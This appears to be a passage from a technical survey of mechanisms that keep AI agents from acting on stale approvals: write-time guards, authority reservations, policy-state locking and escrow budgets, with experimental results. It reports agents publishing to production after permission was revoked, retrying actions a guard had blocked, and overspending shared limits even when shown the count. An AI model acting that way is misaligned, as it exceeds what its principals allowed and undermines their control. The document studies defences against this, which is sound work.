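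Notices worked very well for the three stronger models. Qwen failed 15 times, but in 12 of those failures it sent the write together with the preparation step, before a notice could arrive. The study also compared pairs of runs that were identical up to the change and in which the notice came in time. Unauthorized completions fell from 14 to 3 in Qwen's 22 pairs and from 29 to 0 in Sonnet's 34.

The status tool helped only when the agent used it. GPT checked the tool in almost every run and nearly stopped making unauthorized changes, while Sonnet checked it in a third of its runs and improved much less. Developers who add a status tool therefore can't assume that the agent will consult it at the right time.

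An agent that avoids unauthorized changes by refusing nearly everything is not much use. In a narrower experiment, models saw a record together with the result of a validation check and had to commit the change or abort. They could not look anything up or repeat the check. Qwen committed 207 of the 215 changes that the check had marked as invalid. The other models committed very few of these, but they also rejected many valid changes. GPT aborted all 54 harmless cases, on the grounds that it needed to check again. The option to commit was named "safe_commit", which may have made the models warier.

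### Publishing code after a revocation

The study also followed agents through longer coding jobs in OpenHands, an open-source framework for software agents. The agents had to fix one of two old bugs in Requests, a widely used Python library, then test the code and publish it. A separate release service held one permission for publishing to production, the version that users receive, and another for publishing to staging, a trial area. The agents were told how to check their permission and to publish to staging if they lost permission for production.

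GPT, Fable and Sonnet were each run four times in a scenario where the owner silently revoked the approval for production after the agent had read it. The release service checked only the state of the repository. All 12 runs ended in an unauthorized publication to production, although the code passed its tests every time.

When the release service also checked the permission as part of publishing, it refused to publish in all 12 runs. The agents then published to staging in 11 runs and stopped in the other. No agent had checked its permission before first trying to publish. When the agents received a notice of the revocation, they published to staging in all 12 runs.

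Here too, the design guarantees the refusals. The agents' recovery from them is more informative, since a gate that leaves agents stuck or looking for a way around it would be hard to use. But the instructions had named the permitted alternative, and an agent that has to find one for itself may do worse. In the service tasks, each model had 42 protected runs in which there was still an authorized way to finish after the change. GPT found one in 30 runs, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in nine. Fable succeeded in every run that Anthropic's filter did not refuse.

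Qwen and Gemma published something in only two of their 32 OpenHands runs. They usually ran out of steps before publishing anything, so these runs provide little evidence of how they respond to a refusal.

### Authority reservations

Preventing these races is simpler when one service holds both the approval and the record to be changed, because it can check the approval and write the change in a single transaction. If one service holds the approvals and another holds the tickets, the ticket service can lock its own record but cannot stop someone from revoking the approval in the other service.

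The study tested several defenses in this setup, with the ticket at version 7 throughout. Checking only the ticket's version let the write through after the owner had withdrawn approval, because the ticket had not changed. Checking both services just before the write caught approvals the owner had already withdrawn, but missed those withdrawn after the check.

CommitGate's answer is an authority reservation, an expiring, single-use permission for one exact effect. It works in three steps:

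1. The approval service checks the justification that CommitGate has selected.
2. If the justification is valid, the service issues a reservation that names the approval, the policy version, the exact effect, the ticket's version, an expiry time and a random identifier.
3. The ticket service checks the reservation and uses it up in the same atomic step as the write. It stores the identifier, so nobody can use the reservation twice.

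The ticket service now has everything it needs in one place, but this means a reservation can stay valid after its approval is revoked. In one test, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 of a simulated clock, with expiry at tick 12. The owner revoked the approval at tick 11, but the ticket service still accepted the reservation until the end of tick 12 and refused it at tick 13. The same can happen if a dependency is no longer finished or the path is no longer eligible, because the approval service checks these conditions only when it issues the reservation.

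If a reservation lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε seconds of a common time, the write can happen at most

τ + 2ε

seconds after the reservation was issued. On the two cloud machines in the study, the clocks differed by less than a millisecond, so nearly all of this comes from τ. An operator who needs a revocation to take effect at once needs something else, such as reservations that the approval service can cancel or a commit that both services carry out together.

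A reservation does not remove the gap between check and use, but it lets the operator limit how long the gap lasts. The limit can be short because the approval service issues the reservation after the agent has finished reasoning. With 16 clients working on different tickets, each in a separate process, about 96% of writes finished within a reservation lifetime of 100 milliseconds, and over 99% within 300. When all 16 clients shared one process, the typical delay before using a reservation rose from about 21 milliseconds to 342, and almost every 100-millisecond reservation expired unused.

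Admission, reservation and write together typically took between 47 and 57 milliseconds, which is very little next to the seconds that a model spends choosing an action. CommitGate added between 0.17 and 0.63 milliseconds to the first step, compared with a simpler program that made the same checks and used the same kind of reservation. This difference measures only the time added by CommitGate's own logic, so it does not show how much time a developer would save by having no reservation at all. The study did not test an outage of the approval service or sustained heavy traffic, and it tested revocation during a reservation's lifetime only on the simulated clock.

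Competition for the same ticket was a far bigger problem than the overhead of the checks. When 16 clients obtained reservations for one ticket at the same version, the first write changed the version and the other 15 failed. This happened in all 600 bursts of each configuration on the cloud machines, whether the reservations lasted 100 milliseconds or ten seconds. A longer lifetime could not help because the remaining reservations were for a version that was no longer current.

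## Checks made at the moment of the write

If one service holds both the record an agent wants to change and the facts that make the change safe, it can test those facts as part of the write. Developers can use a version guard, which blocks the write if the record has changed since the agent read it, or a predicate guard, which blocks it only if stated safety facts no longer hold. A version guard requires no knowledge of the task, but it also stops safe actions. In the CommitGate study, for example, edits to unrelated fields cancelled approvals. A predicate guard lets more safe actions through, but someone has to list the facts and may miss some.

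### From optimistic transactions to If-Match

The idea of checking at the end comes from database research. Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, objected that locks add overhead to every transaction to prevent conflicts that may rarely happen. If two processes work at the same speed and each transaction touches one of n records at random, they need a lock only about once in n transactions.

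Their alternative has three phases. In the read phase, a transaction reads freely and makes its changes on private copies. In the validation phase, the database compares what the transaction read with what other transactions have written since it started. If the two overlap, the transaction starts again. Otherwise, the write phase makes its changes visible to other transactions. In the simplest version, validation and writing share a critical section, a stretch of code that only one transaction can run at a time, so no other transaction can write between them.

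The method works best when transactions are short and conflicts are rare. The database keeps a record of only a limited number of recent writes, so a transaction that reads for too long fails validation because the records needed to check it are gone. If a transaction keeps failing, Kung and Robinson suggest rerunning it without releasing the critical section, which in effect locks the whole database until it finishes. This would be drastic for an agent that reasons for ten seconds between reading and writing, because the lock would last at least that long.

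Processors make the same kind of check on a much smaller scale, with an instruction called compare-and-swap. It checks that a location in memory still holds an expected value and, if so, changes it, all in one atomic step. Zheng and colleagues trace the conditional writes that web services now offer back to this instruction.

HTTP, the protocol behind most web services, has supported conditional writes since the 1990s. A server can give each version of a resource an entity tag. A client changing the resource sends the tag back in the If-Match header, and the server makes the change only if the tag still matches. The 1997 specification, reproduced in Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia, gives the purpose as preventing accidental changes to the wrong version. The current standard, *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), keeps the header and includes an error code, 412, for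 a failed precondition.

However, servers do not have to support If-Match, as Thomson (2025) confirmed on the mailing list of the group that maintains the standard. A developer who adds the header to an agent's requests therefore has to find out whether the service acts on it, because a service that ignores the header will perform the write without any check.

Kubernetes can check a write against the version of the whole object or against particular values in it. Every object has a resource version, and a client that replaces an object sends back the version it read. If the object has changed since then, the server rejects the request with a conflict error. According to the documentation, an update may have trouble succeeding when other clients often change the object, even in fields the client isn't editing. A client can instead send a patch, which contains only the differences and can include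 tests on particular values. For example, a patch can raise a counter only if the counter still has the expected value, whatever else in the object has changed.

Kung and Robinson's validation uses only lists of the objects that each transaction read and wrote. They noted that other approaches, which would include this second kind of test, might be more attractive if the system also had information about what the data mean.

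Their method validates everything the transaction read, while If-Match checks only the resource the client is about to change. An agent's decision may depend on several other resources.

### One snapshot, three guards

Zheng and colleagues compared guards on sixteen infrastructure operations, such as restarting a job, granting a role and deleting a stored file. Their test suite, ShiftGuard, pairs changes that make an action unsafe with similar changes that do not.

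Their main example is the snapshot promotion mentioned earlier. The agent reads the snapshot's record at version 17. At that point, the snapshot has passed validation, nobody has promoted it and policy allows the promotion. Something then changes before the write.

| Change before the write | Version afterwards | Is promotion still safe? | Global guard | Version guard | Predicate guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
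| The snapshot fails validation | 18 | No | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| An audit updates its own field in the record | 18 | Yes | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| Monitoring software writes a note elsewhere | 17 | Yes | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

The global guard uses a single counter that rises with every write in the system, so it reacts to all three changes. The version guard uses the record's own version number, which rises the same way for the audit and the failed validation. The predicate guard instead checks whether the snapshot has passed validation, is still unpromoted, has intact data and has permission under the policy.

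In PostgreSQL, each guard is an extra condition on a single update command. The database tests the condition and makes the change in one atomic step, so there is no gap between the check and the write.

### What each guard blocked

The researchers first forced the races by timing a second writer's change to the worst possible moment for the method under test. For a method that checks and then writes, that moment was between the check and the write. Each method went through 3,520 trials: 1,600 with a dangerous change, 1,600 with a harmless one and 320 with no change.

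| Method | Unsafe writes after a dangerous change | Safe writes blocked after a harmless change | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write without checking | 100% | 0% | 0.22 ms |
| Check first, then write separately | 100% | 0% | 0.30 ms |
| Global guard | 0% | 100% | 0.13 ms |
| Version guard | 0% | 80% | 0.10 ms |
| Predicate guard | 0% | 0% | 0.19 ms |
| Serializable transaction | 0% | 0% | 0.68 ms |
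| Row lock | 0% | 0% | 0.52 ms |
| Permission check in another service, then a predicate guard | 20% | 0% | 0.32 ms |

The version guard's 80% reflects how the researchers built the test. Of the 1,600 harmless changes, 1,280 raised the record's version, and the guard blocked those and no others. In a real system, the rate would depend on how often harmless edits touch the records that agents use. The predicate guard's zeros also partly reflect the test's design, because the same team wrote both the guard and the checker that scored it, although it implemented the two separately.

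The serializable transaction and the row lock ran the same safety check in application code and were as accurate as the predicate guard. The serializable transaction had to retry every time the other writer changed the row. The row lock instead made the other writer wait, so the dangerous change usually came after the agent's action. This is why the row lock had the highest share of safe completions, 89.8% against 74.4% for the predicate guard. Waiting adds little delay when the lock lasts only half a millisecond.

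In the last row of the table, a separate service held the permission. The software checked with that service, then made a conditional write that tested everything except the permission. In 320 of the dangerous trials, someone withdrew the permission between those two steps, and all of those writes went through. CommitGate's authority reservations are meant for this case.

### Forced races and timed races

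The separate check let through unsafe writes in all 1,600 dangerous trials, which were 45.5% of the total. In a second experiment, where changes arrived at random times, it let through at most 0.2%.

In that experiment, four agents each made 100 attempts per setting. Each agent paused for 0.05 or 0.3 seconds to imitate a model's reasoning, while one, four or 16 other writers each made about 20 changes a second, many of them dangerous. With 16 writers, 0.3-second pauses and few harmless changes, 66% of unchecked writes were unsafe.

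The separate check did far better because it ran after the agent's "thinking" pause. It could detect any change that arrived during that pause and miss only those that arrived in the fraction of a millisecond between the check and the write. The highest rate, 0.2%, is one unsafe write in 400 attempts. In the forced trials, the researchers placed every dangerous change inside that interval.

The first figure shows what happens when a change occurs between the check and the write, and the second shows how rarely that happened by chance on this test system. The database ran locally, so the gap was very short. It would be longer if the check and the write had to cross a network, or if software did other work between them. An attacker who can time a change, like the one who defeated the repeated file checks in 2005, could also produce something closer to the forced result. Making the check part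 of the write removes the gap, and in these tests it took no more time than checking separately.

The timed runs also show how much work is lost on busy records when a guard blocks safe actions. With 16 writers and the longer pause, the version guard blocked safe actions in 4.8% of attempts when a tenth of the changes were harmless, and in 45.5% when seven tenths were. At the higher share, the predicate guard safely completed 77.8% of attempts, the version guard 33.5% and the global guard 3.5%.

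Even when the system was quiet, with one writer and the shorter pause, the global guard blocked over 90% of attempts, although that writer changed the agent's record in at most 0.5% of them. The counter could also rise when the test itself created new records. Such a guard is practical only where there is almost no other activity.

### Where the version number comes from

A version guard also depends on where the expected version comes from. Zheng and colleagues collected 3,456 proposals from three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B. Each proposal contained an action, a target and the model's expected version of the target. They then replayed the same proposals through two forms of the guard. One used the version number in the proposal, and the other used the number that the agent's runtime (the software that carries out its tool calls) had saved when it read the target.

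The first form allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of cases and the second in none. Suppose a snapshot is at version 17, but the model miscopies this as 18 in its proposal. If the snapshot then fails validation and its record moves to version 18, the guard compares 18 with 18, misses the change, and allows the promotion.

All the unsafe writes in this set came from Phi-4-mini. In 43.7% of its proposals, it gave a different version number from the one it had seen, and its rate of unsafe writes was 14.7%. Llama-3.2-3B, tested separately, had a rate of 14.8% in one collection of proposals and 31.7% in another. The rates for two larger models, Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B, were 0.1% and 1.1%. Today's leading models, which the study did not test, may copy version numbers more reliably still, but there is little reason to depend on that, because the runtime already has the number and can attach it to the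 write without involving the model. Kubernetes likewise requires clients to return resource versions unmodified.

The study also found that a model's confidence could not serve as a gate. The confidence the models stated with each proposal predicted safety about as well as chance, and they put 87% of proposals in the top tenth of the scale.

### Conditions missing from the list

A predicate guard tests only the conditions its author wrote down. Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of this by removing or damaging the conditions one at a time. Without the policy condition, the guard allowed every action whose permission had just been withdrawn. It did the same when it read the policy from an outdated cache.

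Removing the test for intact data, however, caused no unsafe writes, because the test for whether the effect had already happened caught the same cases. When the researchers removed both tests, the guard failed in a quarter of the trials in which an earlier attempt had partly succeeded. Developers therefore can't conclude that a condition is unnecessary just because removing it alone causes no failures.

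The researchers also prepared five hazards that the original conditions did not cover:

- Someone adds a new reference to a file that the agent is about to delete.
- The approval for granting a role expires.
- Someone promotes a newer snapshot of the same dataset.
- Another replacement of the same login credential begins.
- The pool of workers runs out of quota before the agent scales up a job.

The predicate guard let all five changes through in all 20 trials of each. The version guard stopped the three in the middle of the list because they altered the record itself. It rejects any change to the record, which was an advantage here because it needs no list of dangers. The version guard and the global guard both missed the other two changes, which were in separate tables and did not affect the target's version or the test system's global counter.

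In the deletion case, the original guard checks a reference count stored in the file's own record. A new reference goes into another table, so the count stays at zero and the deletion proceeds. The obvious repair for this omission is to make the deletion command search the reference table as well. The researchers tested this at PostgreSQL's read committed isolation level, with 100 trials for each combination.

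| What the deletion does | Unsafe deletions when the reference was already committed | Unsafe deletions when another transaction was still adding the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the file's record | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Also searches the reference table | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Locks the file's record, then makes both checks | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The search alone can miss a reference that another transaction is adding. That transaction locks the file's record and adds the reference, but has not yet committed when the deletion command starts. The deletion takes a snapshot of the database and waits for the lock. When the other transaction commits and releases the lock, the deletion continues, but it still searches its original snapshot, which does not contain the new reference.

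The repair that worked splits the deletion into two commands within one transaction. The first takes the lock, waiting if necessary. The second searches the reference table. Because it begins after the wait, it gets a new view that includes the reference. The median time for a deletion rose only from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

The repair protects the file only if every program that adds references takes the same lock. A team that controls only the agent's tools can write a better condition, but it cannot make other programs take the lock. The sixteen operations are therefore a fairly easy test, since most of their conditions concern facts stored in one row.

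### What the agent does after a refusal

When a guard blocks an action, the agent may try again. Zheng and colleagues studied 1,839 blocked actions that would have been unsafe to repeat, and varied the information given to the model in each refusal. The table shows how often each model tried to repeat the action.

| Information in the refusal | All models | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma4-8B | Qwen3-4B | Phi-4-mini |
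|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The version changed, with a copy of the record that might be outdated | 48.2% | 96.5% | 43.3% | 26.9% | 21.8% |
| The version changed, with the current record | 26.6% | 86.7% | 9.8% | 1.2% | 5.3% |
| A precondition failed, with the current record | 5.2% | 13.3% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Which condition failed, and the value found | 1.6% | 4.6% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

For three of the four models, most of the improvement came from seeing the current record. An outdated copy can seem to confirm that the action is still needed. The problem was worst when the action had already taken effect but the copy did not yet show it. In those cases, the models tried the action again 81.9% of the time.

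Unlike the other three models, Llama usually tried again even when it had the current record, and stopped mainly when the refusal described the problem as a failed precondition. Llama accounts for about 85% of the retries in the second row, so the pooled 26.6% doesn't represent the other three well. Naming the exact condition reduced retries by another 3.6 percentage points overall, less than the five points the researchers had set in advance as a meaningful difference.

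These figures count attempts, and a predicate guard would block each of them again, but a version guard might not. If the runtime records a fresh read of the snapshot at version 18 and the agent proposes the same promotion, the version now matches, even though the snapshot has failed validation. A version guard protects against outdated information, but not against a model that misjudges correct information. All four models were small and ran in compressed form, so more capable models may respond differently to the same messages.

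### Selective revalidation

Version and predicate guards can also work together. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype called ATR that rechecks a decision when a version changes, rather than automatically discarding it.

In one example, an agent proposes a refund of £80. The order arrived, the item was defective, nobody has refunded it yet, and the agent may refund up to £100. While the proposal waits for approval, one of five changes occurs. Each raises a version number, so a strict version check would stop the refund every time.

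| Change while the refund is waiting | ATR's response |
|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Refresh the name and continue |
| The refund limit falls to £90 | Keep the refund |
| A correction shows that the item was not defective | Make a new plan |
| The refund limit falls to £50 | Block |
| Another worker issues the refund | Block |

When the agent decides, ATR records what the agent read, what it concluded and which conditions must remain true. Each condition must be testable by code, such as "the amount does not exceed the limit". The model's written reasoning may help an auditor, but it cannot authorize an action. If a record changes, ATR looks up the pending actions that depend on it and tests only the affected conditions.

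Just before the action, ATR reads the required facts again. If the conditions hold, it passes the versions it has just read to the service that will make the change, which proceeds only if those versions still match. If the record has changed since ATR read it, the service rejects the write and ATR repeats its check. A change that leaves the conditions true therefore requires only another check, whereas a strict version rule would require a new plan.

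The researchers repeated 15 test cases, five each for refunds, cloud repairs and purchasing, to make 210,000 runs. In 84,000 of these, the original action was still safe. A rule that replans after every version change discarded all 84,000 safe actions, while ATR kept them all and allowed no unsafe action. No language model took part, and the developers wrote both the conditions and the expected answers, so the perfect score shows only that the code follows its rules, not how well anyone could write such rules for a real agent.

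A simpler program that retested every condition gave the same answers as ATR, but more slowly. With 4,093 recorded reads, it took 2,596 microseconds, while ATR took 9.3 microseconds. Even the slower time is far less than a model spends reasoning, and neither includes the time to fetch current facts from other services.

Lyu, Ren and colleagues also set out when ATR can guarantee that no action commits after a critical condition has become false. Five things must hold:

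- ATR has a recorded link from every relevant fact to the action.
- The code that tests each condition is correct.
- Any change that could affect a condition also changes the version of the record involved.
- The versions sent with the write come from the same reading that ATR tested.
- The target service checks all those versions and makes the change in one atomic step.

The fourth requirement rules out a version number that a model has copied from memory. The fifth is hard to meet when the facts belong to different services. In one test, the refund limit was in a separate policy record, and someone lowered it after ATR's check. When the target service compared only the order's version, the refund went through in all 100 repetitions, because the order had not changed. When the service also compared the policy's version, it rejected the refund all 100 times. The test repeated a single sequence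 of events, so it shows that the failure can happen, but not how often.

The first requirement is just as strict. The researchers randomly deleted the only link between an action and a critical fact in 1%, 5% and 10% of trials, and ATR wrongly allowed the action in 0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97% of trials, respectively. If developers know the conditions but are unsure which inputs matter, they can link the decision to everything the agent received, though this requires more rechecking. The extra links do not help if the condition itself is missing, as it was for the five hazards that got past Zheng and colleagues' predicate guard.

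## Budgets, stock and quotas that several agents share

A guard on one record works when that record contains the facts that make an action safe. But a spending limit applies to the total of many actions, and every purchase by one agent leaves less for the others. Stock, airline seats and cloud quotas work the same way. Each agent's action can be within the limit when its gate checks, but together the actions can exceed it.

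### Two transfers and one budget

Peng and Wu give the example of a team that may spend 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit, one from Alice's account and the other from Bob's.

| Step | Transfer from Alice | Transfer from Bob | Team's spending afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gate reads 9, calculates 10 and allows it | | 9 |
| 2 | | The gate reads 9, calculates 10 and allows it | 9 |
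| 3 | The transfer commits | | 10 |
| 4 | | The transfer commits | 11 |

Both verdicts were correct when the gate gave them, but the second was out of date by step 4. Peng and Wu call this stale authorization, which means acting on an "allow" after the facts that justified it have changed.

Software that compares only the accounts the two transfers write to misses the conflict. One transfer changes Alice's account and the other changes Bob's, so a version guard on each account would let both through. They conflict over the team's total, which the gate read for each transfer and each transfer then raised. Write skew follows the same pattern. The database may correctly add 1 twice and record a total of 11, but the second transfer should not have happened.

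Peng and Wu express this with two sets of facts. W_i is the set that the effect of operation i changes, and R_j is the set that the rules read when judging operation j. The operations conflict if

W_i ∩ R_j ≠ ∅

even if they write to different accounts.

Many gates use a policy engine, a program that applies written rules to each request. The engine can apply a rule against transfers of more than 10 credits using only the request, but for a rule about the team's daily spending it also needs the current total. The application often looks up that total and sends it with the request. The engine then checks a copy of the total and cannot stop another agent from changing the original before the transfer commits.

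### Policy-state serializability

Peng and Wu define the policy state, S, as all the facts that the rules may consult, such as spending totals, stock levels and approvals. It may be a small part of a company's data. Their standard for concurrent actions is policy-state serializability. A concurrent run meets it if running the actions one at a time in some order, with the rules checked immediately before each effect, would give the same decisions, effects and final policy state.

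In that order, let S_i be the policy state just before operation i. The decision d_i and the next policy state are:

d_i = P_i(req_i, Q_i(S_i, req_i))

S_{i+1} = E_i(S_i, req_i) if d_i is "allow"

S_{i+1} = S_i if d_i is "deny"

Here req_i is the request, Q_i looks up the values the rules need, P_i applies the rules to them, and E_i is the effect of the action on the policy state.

In the budget example, S_1 is 9. The rule allows the first transfer, so S_2 is 10. It then denies the second, so S_3 is also 10. The run that reached 11 contained two "allow" decisions. Running the transfers one after the other, in either order, produces only one, so the run was not policy-state serializable.

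The order must also respect real time, as in strict serializability. An action waiting for approval enters the order only when the system finally allows or denies it.

### How MasuGate finds and protects the facts

MasuGate, Peng and Wu's prototype, enforces this standard by locking the facts behind a decision until the effect commits. To lock them, it has to identify which facts a rule will read. An ordinary program could read anything, so MasuGate requires rules to be written in a small language with no loops and no calls to arbitrary code. A rule can get outside facts only through registered lookups, such as one for a team's spending over the past 24 hours.

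The service that owns the budget gives each lookup a scope, which is a name for the shared facts behind it, such as "team-budget:research". It also declares which scopes each action reads or changes. MasuGate then works as follows:

1. When someone adds a rule, MasuGate lists the lookups in it.
2. When a request arrives, MasuGate fills in details such as the team's name, which gives it the exact scopes that the rule and the action need.
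3. It locks those scopes and applies the rule to the current values.
4. If the rule allows the action, MasuGate commits the effect before releasing the locks.

The transfers from Alice and Bob need the same scope, so one waits. When its turn comes, the lookup returns 10 and the rule denies the transfer. A transfer by another team uses a different scope and can go ahead at the same time. The agent receives only the result, not a permission that it could use later.

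Declaring more scopes than necessary makes some actions wait needlessly. If a service omits a scope, MasuGate does not lock the facts in that scope and cannot detect the omission. Peng and Wu prove that the method gives policy-state serializability if the declarations are complete and every change to the policy state goes through MasuGate.

A developer could get the same protection by writing the budget rule into a database transaction by hand, but every change to the rule would then require changing the trusted code that moves the money. Peng and Wu tried five changes, such as adding a limit for each agent or extending the spending period to a week. The handwritten version required changing 22 lines of trusted code, while MasuGate required changing 4, plus 18 lines in the rules themselves.

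### Tests with competing requests

Peng and Wu first sent 256 transfer requests against a budget with room for 50. When the software checked the budget without coordinating the requests, about 80 transfers committed. Cedar, an established policy engine, produced nearly the same result when the application supplied the total. A single global lock, handwritten transactions and MasuGate each let exactly 50 through.

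A global lock is simpler than MasuGate, but it makes every action wait its turn, even when the actions use different budgets. The researchers compared the two by running 512 transfers from 32 clients across 16 budgets. When the work done under the lock took almost no time, MasuGate completed 88.9 transfers a second, 13% fewer than the global lock. When each transfer involved 10 milliseconds of such work, MasuGate completed 86.4 a second and the global lock only 52.7. This advantage depends on having many separate budgets, because MasuGate also handles actions one at a time when they draw on the same budget.

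Another test imitated a purchasing department. Each workflow chose an item, checked several limits, waited for simulated reasoning or human approval, and then placed the order. The limits covered each agent's daily running costs, each team's budget and the stock of each item. Half the workflows competed for the same busy teams and items.

The test compared MasuGate with two other agent governance tools, Omnigent and Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit (AGT). Microsoft (2026) announced AGT in April as an open-source toolkit that enforces policies in less than a millisecond. However, the test included a delay of at least 50 milliseconds after the decision, so even a fast decision could still go stale.

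| Tool | Workflows committed | Valid when committed |
|---|---|---|
| AGT | 71.6 | 59.0 |
| Omnigent | 107.6 | 66.2 |
| MasuGate, rechecking before the commit | 70.6 | 70.6 |
| MasuGate, reserving capacity in advance | 70.6 | 70.6 |

The figures are averages over five runs of 256 workflows. AGT never broke the limit on an agent's daily costs, because its built-in cost guard checks that budget and charges it in one atomic step. But it overspent a team budget and oversold an item in every run, because the data on both was in a separate database. Omnigent broke all three kinds of limit.

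The workflows were scripted and used no language model, so the test shows what happens under a chosen amount of competition, not how often real agents would compete. The researchers also chose to have AGT and Omnigent decide on team budgets and stock before the database changed, which is a common arrangement. A developer who put those decisions and the database changes in one protected transaction could get a different result.

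### Live models and shared limits

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) reproduced the race with three agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. They shared a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a US cent. The software checked the budget before each call to the model but recorded the cost only afterwards, and all three calls passed the check before any cost was recorded. Each call cost 23 units, so together they spent 69, exceeding the budget by 9.

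This happened in all 30 trials. It never happened when the software used a lock and deducted an estimated cost before each call. The settings made the trials almost identical, so the results show how the race works but provide little evidence of how often it would occur elsewhere.

Khan also collected 63 reports of budget overruns in real agent software. Of the 110 entries in the wider catalogue, which also covers missing features and feature requests, 11 involved delegating work to several agents and 27 involved retry loops. Races are therefore only one way to overspend. The catalogue can't show how common overruns are, because Khan searched for projects that had reported them.

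In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) tested whether agents would respect a shared limit if they could see how much they had used. Each team had a planner, an executor and a verifier running on GPT-6 Sol, which shared a limit of 20 commands. Without a visible count, teams exceeded the limit in all five runs, using 57 to 72 commands. Showing them the current count reduced the median from 70 to 29, but four of the five teams still went over. When the software refused any command after the 20th, all five teams stayed within the limit, and average progress on the task did not fall.

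Teams overspent even when they could see the current count, so these runs do not isolate a timing race. They suggest that giving agents up-to-date information cannot replace enforcing the limit, although five runs per method is a small sample.

Enforcement also has to cover the limit that agents are exceeding. In an earlier set of 27 runs, Heng's guard made no difference because it tracked a ledger that the task already kept within bounds. The teams were exceeding a separate limit on shell commands, which the guard did not count.

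### Waiting for a person

Human approval can turn a gap of seconds into one of hours, and other agents may keep spending in the meantime. Suppose the team has again spent 9 of its 10 credits, and the transfer from Alice is waiting for a manager when the request to transfer from Bob arrives. Software can respond in different ways:

- **Recheck at the end.** The transfer from Bob takes the last credit. When the manager approves the transfer from Alice, the software checks the budget again and refuses it.
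- **Hold the budget.** The transfer from Bob waits until the manager decides. If the transfer from Alice goes ahead, the software then refuses the one from Bob.
- **Reserve capacity.** The software sets aside 1 credit for the transfer from Alice and refuses the one from Bob immediately.

All these methods keep spending within the limit. Rechecking also satisfies policy-state serializability, but it can waste the manager's decision. Holds and capacity reservations keep room in the budget for the approved action, but they can block later requests. If the manager rejects Alice's transfer, a reservation will have blocked Bob's unnecessarily.

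Holds and reservations differ more when there are credits to spare. If the team had spent only 5 credits, a hold would still make the transfer from Bob wait, but a reservation for 1 credit would leave 4 available, so the transfer could proceed.

Peng and Wu compared the methods using 64 clients and up to 64 teams. One transfer in ten waited one second for approval. The table shows how many approvals became invalid, and how many unrelated transfers committed during that second.

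| Method | Approvals invalidated | Unrelated transfers committed, 8 teams | 16 teams | 64 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one global lock until approval | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MasuGate, recheck at the end | 100% | 100% | 75.0% | 18.0% |
| MasuGate, hold the budget | 0% | 100% | 39.1% | 7.5% |
| MasuGate, reserve capacity | 0% | 100% | 56.2% | 12.4% |

Rechecking invalidated every approval because the test included competing requests that used up the budget first. More approvals would remain valid if fewer requests drew on the budget or if it were far from its limit.

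The slower progress with many teams is partly a limitation of the prototype, because the figure for rechecking also fell to 18% even though rechecking holds nothing during the wait. Peng and Wu attribute the additional slowdown with holds and reservations to queues and database work while many approvals and rival requests were pending. Reservations did better than holds because they refused rival requests at once instead of keeping them waiting.

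Reservations work only for things that can be divided into amounts. If a rule depends on something that can't be divided, such as a customer's risk score, the software has to use a hold or check again.

A capacity reservation also does not guarantee that the permission behind an action will last. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* observes that permission passed on through such a reservation may persist after it is revoked at the source, as with an authority reservation.

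### Escrow

Database researchers faced the same choice between rechecking and reserving in the 1970s and 1980s. IBM's Fast Path system, designed in 1974 and 1975, handled quantities that many transactions changed, such as the stock of a popular product. It checked the quantity when a program asked for it and again when the transaction committed. The first check didn't guarantee that the stock would be available, because other orders could take it before the second check.

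*The Escrow Transactional Method* (O'Neil, 1986) describes a way to guarantee stock during a long wait. In one example, a customer asks what ten gross of widgets would cost. The clerk works out the price and confirms that the goods are available, but someone else may buy them before the customer decides. Locking the whole stock record would prevent this, but it would also stop all other sales. O'Neil's method sets aside only the quantity in question, much as a bank holds part of an account's balance in escrow for a particular purpose.

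The database grants a request only if it could still succeed whatever happens to the other pending requests. Since any of those may commit or be cancelled, the database tracks the lowest and highest values the stock could reach. The idea of using a range came from earlier work by Andreas Reuter. For each reservation, O'Neil added a record that can survive a crash.

The table follows an example from the paper, starting with 100 items.

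| Event | Lowest possible stock | Highest possible stock |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| Order 1 reserves 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Order 2 asks for 50 on condition that at least 20 remain; the database refuses | 50 | 100 |
| Order 2 reserves 20 on condition that at least 30 remain | 30 | 100 |
| Order 1 asks for 20 more; the database refuses, because only 10 might remain | 30 | 100 |
| A customer begins to return 30 | 30 | 130 |
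| Order 1 commits | 30 | 80 |
| The customer cancels order 2 | 50 | 80 |
| The return commits | 80 | 80 |

The first refusal was cautious, because there would have been enough stock for the larger version of order 2 if order 1 had later fallen through. Reuter's method made requests wait in such cases, but this can cause a deadlock, in which several orders each wait for stock that another has reserved. O'Neil's method refuses immediately and leaves any retry to the program. O'Neil expected these borderline cases to be rare in most businesses, because a product usually has plenty of stock for a long time and then runs out quickly.

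Escrow relies on additions and subtractions giving the same total in any order. An agent can therefore use it only if its tools make requests like "take 20" rather than "set the stock to 30".

Oracle's database now offers a version of this called Lock-Free Reservation. A developer marks a column as reservable, and transactions can then update it without locking the row. Early presentations of the feature used the keyword ESCROW, as sstetsen-Oracle (2023) pointed out in a forum question.

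### How much to reserve

The software can reserve exactly 20 widgets for an order of 20, but the cost of a language model call is harder to know in advance because it depends on how much the model writes. The software therefore has to reserve a high estimate and return what the call does not use.

Reserving budget for each call can block work that the budget could cover. In Khan's test, the software reserved 31 units per call from a budget of 60, so it allowed only one call, although two would have cost 46. Khan's default method typically reserved four to six times the actual cost. A more exact method came close to the actual cost but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

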